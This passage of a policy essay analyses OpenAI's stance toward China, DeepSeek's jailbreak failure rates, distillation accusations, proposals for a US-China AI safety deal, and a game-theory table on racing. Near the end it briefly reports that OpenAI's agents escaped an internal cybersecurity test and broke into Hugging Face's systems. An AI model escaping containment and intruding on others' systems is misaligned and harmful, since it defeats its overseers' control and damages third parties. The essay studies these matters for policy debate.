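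CAISI later found a similar gap. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. DeepSeek had not fixed the problem by 2026, when *Security Stress Test* reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of its newer model, V4 Pro, 98 to 100 percent of the time.

So Lehane was right that DeepSeek's models give harmful help more easily, at least under attack, but he was wrong about the reason. He said this reflected how the CCP views violations of American intellectual property. Yet Futurism reported that Llama 3.1, an open model from the American company Meta, failed 96 percent of the time in the same Cisco test. Cisco suspected DeepSeek's low-cost training methods. A Chinese company can also do better under the same government. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found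 that this model from Beijing refused most malicious hacking questions even under a public jailbreak, and that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. But it also helped with all ten tasks that involved building software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model from any country can also remove its refusals.

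CAISI isn't a neutral party. When it published the 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees it, said that "American AI dominates", while CAISI itself called the results preliminary, according to MeriTalk. But CAISI also publishes results unfavorable to American companies. Although it found in 2025 that a comparable American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best, in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. It also found V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in capability.

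### Did OpenAI ask for a ban?

Much of the coverage in March 2025 reported that OpenAI wanted DeepSeek banned. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* described a ban on its use by governments, the military and intelligence services, and Internet Governance Project (2025) wrote that OpenAI was urging Washington to ban its Chinese competitor. Lehane's wording was narrower. He listed security requirements for Tier I, the group of favoured countries that would get American chips most freely. To protect American technology in data centres there, these "could include" a ban on certain Chinese equipment and on Chinese models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". He did not ask the government to stop Americans from using DeepSeek. He also proposed coordinated global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the CCP, but his example was Huawei's chips.

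OpenAI later said in a statement carried by All Global News that it wanted to give more countries access to American computing power on condition that their data centres avoided risky Chinese technology. This fits the text, but a condition on data centres could still have had broad effects. Businesses that use DeepSeek's open weights often rent the machines that run them. If regulators had read "models" broadly, cloud companies in dozens of countries would have had to stop hosting the weights, even though this hosting keeps user data away from DeepSeek.

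### What OpenAI wanted at home

The same submission used DeepSeek to argue for changes in American law. Lehane proposed that companies could volunteer to share information about risks with the federal government and let it test their models, through a single "front door" at the Commerce Department. In return, they would get protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. Lehane argued that states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, and that this gives China an advantage. He has a point about enforcement, especially for models whose weights anyone can download. But his proposal would have replaced binding state rules with a voluntary scheme.

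OpenAI wanted the government to defend fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. Lehane argued that Chinese developers will train on copyrighted material whatever the law says, and that if American companies cannot, "the race for AI is effectively over". The first claim is plausible, but the second assumes that companies must go without any material they can't use for free, and OpenAI already pays several publishers for licences. Losing on fair use would raise costs and reduce the data available for training, but Lehane did not estimate by how much. He also asked for faster security approvals so that federal agencies could buy AI products sooner.

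The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet-policy scholars, accused OpenAI of using democratic language to disguise protectionism. OpenAI certainly stood to gain, since DeepSeek was giving away something close to what OpenAI sold. That interest is a reason to check each of OpenAI's claims, though it doesn't make them false. R1 is easy to jailbreak, and Chinese law does impose a duty to help the country's intelligence services, but the claims about subsidy, state control and training for the CCP are poorly supported.

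OpenAI's self-interest is a more serious problem for its requests, because the evidence about DeepSeek doesn't support them. Weak safeguards in a Chinese model don't justify exempting OpenAI from state safety laws. If anything, they are a reason to require every developer to test its models. DeepSeek's disregard for writers' claims to payment doesn't weaken those claims.

The White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. Several of its measures matched what OpenAI wanted, but the White House had received more than 10,000 comments, so the matches don't prove influence. Lehane had suggested checking foreign models for back doors and malign influence, and the plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence. The administration also backed exports of American AI to allies, open-weight models and faster permits for data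 centres. OpenAI got only part of what it wanted on state laws. The plan told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they awarded AI-related funding, but it did not override those rules. Overriding them would take an act of Congress, as Lehane had acknowledged. The plan did not address copyright.

### The dispute over distillation

In January 2025, Fortune (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, a practice known as distillation. Lehane did not accuse DeepSeek of distillation in March. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to build competing models. In April, the House committee concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation.

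OpenAI made its own case in a letter to the committee on 12 February 2026. The letter's subject was "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", according to Mahmood's testimony to the same committee. OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, using third-party routers that hid where requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, according to a Reuters report in The News. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. These accusations are much more specific than those of March 2025. OpenAI was well placed to make them because it can see its own traffic, but outsiders, who can't see that traffic, have to rely on OpenAI's account of who was behind the requests.

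OpenAI's complaint is in tension with its position on copyright. It wants to learn from other people's work without permission, yet objects when DeepSeek learns from OpenAI's. The cases differ because DeepSeek allegedly evaded access controls and broke terms of service. But OpenAI defended its own training by arguing that it does not erode the commercial value of the works it uses, and many authors and publishers would disagree.

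The US government took up the complaint in 2026. In an April memo covered by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, warned that distillation also lets foreign companies strip out safety protections. By July, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration was accusing another Chinese company, Moonshot, of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Kratsios still called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to large-scale, covert copying. Prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026), though they were using weights that the Chinese companies had chosen to release.

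The three security agencies said in their September advisory that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used proxies known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They say that DeepSeek copied twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek could not have used either to train the R1 that alarmed Washington in January 2025. It kept updating V3 during 2025, which may explain part of the mismatch in dates, and the error does not refute the wider accusation.

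A US official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, said Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July 2026. According to the US official, they also said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that some researchers had described their methods openly. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models.

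The government documents, the clearest public evidence so far of the state's role, encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to copy American models. This looks like industrial policy rather than direct orders. How much the copying matters is still in dispute. The US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. If Washington is right, building stronger American models will not by itself secure the lead that OpenAI wants, because Chinese companies can improve their own models by distilling the stronger ones they can reach.

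## Can Altman's 2026 call for a US-China deal be squared with the case for beating China?

On 19 February 2026, a week after OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek's copying, Altman told an AI summit in New Delhi that the world might need an international body to coordinate AI. He and Lehane then turned this idea into a series of proposals, and by September Altman was urging Trump and Xi to make a deal.

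### Who would make the rules

In New Delhi, Altman wanted "something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), and stressed that it should be able to react quickly to changing circumstances. He did not say who would write its rules or who could join. He did not name China either, although he admitted that "we don't know how to think about" a superintelligence aligned with dictators, according to Digital Watch's transcript.

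In May, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Lehane said OpenAI would support a US-led global body on AI governance with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He thought it could resemble the IAEA, to which China belongs. One way to set it up would be to link CAISI with the AI safety institutes other countries are creating.

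Altman's op-ed in the Financial Times on 1 July still called for American leadership but added an incentive to cooperate. He proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others that would set standards, assess capabilities and risks, and make the technology available "to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He also hoped it would restrain AI companies when commercial pressure pushed them to race unsafely. Membership would depend on conduct, so China could in principle qualify. But the idea grew out of a G7 summit, and Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) lists Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and Korea, but not China, as the other countries that joined the discussion there.

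OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, has a section headed "The United States should lead". The standards would extend to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). Curi's *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* (2026) reported that the world's safety institutes would help set the standards through CAISI, an office of the US Commerce Department. Countries would also share a system for classifying incidents, whether in testing or in the real world, and for reporting alignment problems. China could take part, but only by working through CAISI.

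Two days later Altman addressed the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat. According to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026), he asked for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid incident reports and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. Governments would have the final say. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

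### The one-page deal

Altman came closest to describing a treaty in an interview with Fortune on 11 September. *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that Trump and Xi could agree on something "that should be easy to agree to", and that it would fit on a page. Unlike the forum and the standards plan, the agreement would have two equal parties, with neither leading.

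Altman's proposed deal addresses loss of control through rules on development, testing and monitoring that both countries must meet "before anyone proceeds". It also addresses concentration of power through oversight, by both countries or an international body, to catch anyone who breaks the rules and to stop either country "running away" with the technology.

Altman needs the second part to make the first acceptable. Each country worries that the other will reach superintelligence first, so neither will accept safety rules that might leave it behind. When asked whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would be enough, Altman said it probably would not be. These principles fit on a page, but the two governments would disagree on details that need more room, such as which tests a model must pass, who inspects the data centres and how large a lead counts as running away.

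### When a deal would help

A simple example with invented numbers shows why two rivals might need an agreement even if both fear a catastrophe. Suppose that a country gains 10 if it races alone, and its rival loses 10. If both race, these gains and losses cancel out. In a catastrophe, each country loses 1,000. If each country that races adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, its racing causes an average loss of 5 for both itself and its rival.

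| | Each racer adds 0.5% | Each racer adds 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races alone | +5 for the racer, −15 for the rival | −10 for the racer, −30 for the rival |
| Both race | −10 each | −40 each |

At 0.5 percent, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing brings 5 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −10 instead of −15 if the rival races. So both race and get −10 each, although both would get 0 if they held back. A deal that both could trust would leave each country better off by 10.

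At 2 percent, a country does better by holding back, whatever its rival does and even without a deal. The threshold is 1 percent, where the average loss from its own racing (1,000 × 1%) equals the 10 it hopes to gain.

Each government acts on the risk it believes in. If American officials put the risk at 2 percent and Chinese officials put it at 0.5 percent, the United States holds back, China races, and the Americans expect to lose 30. Shared tests and incident reports could therefore be valuable before any treaty, because they give both governments the same evidence. Altman told the Security Council that catastrophic risk was unacceptable whether people put it at 10 percent or 0.1 percent. But in the example, a government that thought its own racing added only a 0.1 percent risk would still expect to gain 9 by racing, so an agreement is most needed when estimates are low.

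The agreement also has to be verifiable, though not perfectly. Suppose that at 0.5 percent one country cheats, and that if inspectors catch it, the other country starts racing early enough to cancel the cheater's lead. The cheating country gets 5 if it goes undetected and −10 if it is caught. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught is above one in three.

This result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If a country gained 100 by racing alone and its rival lost 100, inspectors would have to catch cheats more than 90 percent of the time, and the risk needed to make a country hold back without a deal would rise from 1 percent to 10 percent. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance will see the prize as very large. When OpenAI tells Washington how much depends on winning, it makes the deal Altman wants harder to keep.

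### A reversal or a consistent view?

The case for a reversal rests more on Lehane's record than on Altman's. In 2025 Lehane wanted to keep American AI from China, and OpenAI's Blueprint gave China no part in setting safety standards. By May 2026 he wanted China included in the body that would set them. Altman had already asked for common guardrails by video link to a Beijing conference in 2023, and he called for a dialogue with China even in his op-ed on democratic AI.

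OpenAI also kept arguing for rivalry while it proposed cooperation. Two weeks after the Financial Times op-ed, Lehane wrote of a "US-led democratic AI stack", tools for "the good guys", and a global approach to safety "built on democratic values". On 9 September, two days before the Fortune interview, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for international standards on when AI development should slow or stop, and defended strong safeguards as a foundation for "lasting American leadership".

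The texts fit the second reading better, in which the United States should lead and still bargain with China over dangers they share. Those two aims are compatible. A government can want the 10 in the example without being willing to risk the 1,000, and the IAEA began work in 1957 while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their nuclear arsenals.

Even so, OpenAI has left some conflicts between the two aims unresolved, most seriously over the American lead. Altman's deal would stop either country from getting far ahead in AI, whereas Lehane wants American leadership to last. Both are possible only if the United States accepts a limit on its lead. Neither man has said what that limit should be, though a Chinese negotiator would probably ask about it first.

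Another conflict is over access. The forum would offer AI to every country that follows its rules, but OpenAI blocks users in China and has not said whether China would get access if it joined and complied. Membership of the network of safety institutes is also unclear. In OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI*, cooperation among the institutes is for "democracies and like-minded nations", but Lehane had suggested in May that the same institutes could form the basis of a body that includes China.

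The word "democratic" has taken on a second meaning that partly hides these conflicts. In 2024 Altman contrasted democratic AI with the AI of authoritarian governments, but at the UN he contrasted it with decisions made by a few private labs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise uses the term to cover rules for labs, tests by public bodies, and a plan for pacing AI development that includes international collaboration. Altman could use the word in this sense in front of China's ambassador without giving offence. Yet he also told the Council that decisions should fall to "governments accountable to the people that they serve", and China's government does not answer to voters. He could reply that arms-control treaties have never required both sides to be democracies, and that accountability matters for how Washington decides what to sign. That reply would be reasonable,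 but it gives up the idea of a global framework built on democratic values.

OpenAI did change its position on state AI safety laws. In 2025 Lehane argued that they would give China an advantage. In July 2026 he praised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although he still wanted a single national standard. Altman went further at the Security Council and denied that OpenAI was locked in a race that prevented it from slowing down. He said it had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. ABC News pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since their first calls to pace AI development. If Altman is right that OpenAI can slow down on its own, competition with China is a weaker reason to spare it from regulation.

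The latest statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), still contains both arguments. Altman and Brockman wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they also wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

### What stands in the way

Trump is the most immediate obstacle. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" attempts to regulate AI globally, and that it led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to create a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). This seems to rule out the US-led forum, at least while Trump is president. But a deal between two governments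 needs no global regulator, and Trump could present it as his own achievement, which is presumably why Altman mentioned the Nobel Prize.

Distrust between the two countries would be harder to overcome. Washington accuses Chinese companies of stealing capabilities through distillation, and Beijing accuses Washington of trying to monopolise AI. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes China's reaction in September to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Much like OpenAI, Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips from China while cooperating with it on slowing AI down. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". OpenAI has little reason to expect a warmer reception, since it also restricts access in China and says that the United States must protect its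 lead.

Some people with experience of US-China relations are more hopeful. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build a dialogue on AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but unnecessary for now. She said Trump and Xi only had to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, which would give others the political space to do more.

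China also has less need of an American forum than it had in 2023. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that in July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against "digital hegemony" and cliques that force countries to take sides. Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, said that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. A forum that rewards countries with access to AI for following American-led rules is close to what Fu and Pakistan objected to. Beijing could more easily accept the deal Altman described to Fortune, since neither country would have to join the other's organisation.

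Fu wanted countries to promote open-source models, which is China's own approach, and a recent incident helped his case. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models but switched to an open Chinese one because the American models' safeguards got in the way. Dividing AI into democratic and authoritarian would not lead anyone to expect a threat from an American lab to be countered partly with a Chinese model. Roytburg also noted that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing regime that OpenAI and Anthropic want. Altman answered that standards should not lock in incumbents and should support developers of both open and closed models.

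The last obstacle is inspection. Inspectors can examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, but developers train frontier models inside data centres where outsiders can see very little, as SiliconANGLE pointed out. If a developer's own controls can fail to contain its models, as in the Hugging Face incident, a foreign inspector will struggle to confirm that those models are safe. Counting chips and measuring electricity use would be easier and might reveal a large secret training run. In the example, that could be enough when the prize is small, but not when either side believes the winner takes everything. Amodei suggested to the Council that governments begin with narrow promises, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check each other. This seems more realistic than starting with Altman's second part, which requires each country to reveal how far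 ahead it is.

### What the 2026 talks produced

A few days before Altman's UN address, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Roytburg reported that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although American and Chinese officials had held one in Geneva in May 2024. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 24 September, just before he met Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi said AI must always remain under human control. After the summit, the US government announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

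Incident reporting was the easiest of OpenAI's requests to grant, since it doesn't require either country to slow down or admit inspectors. Sasha Baker, who runs national security policy at OpenAI, called communication a "starting place" in *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China* (Capelouto, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they both saw a need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any, according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that neither government had put this in writing. This may meet Sacks's standard, because both presidents have now publicly acknowledged that AI needs some limits, but it falls far short of Altman's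 deal. Neither summit produced published rules on development, testing or monitoring, or any way to check whether one country is running ahead.
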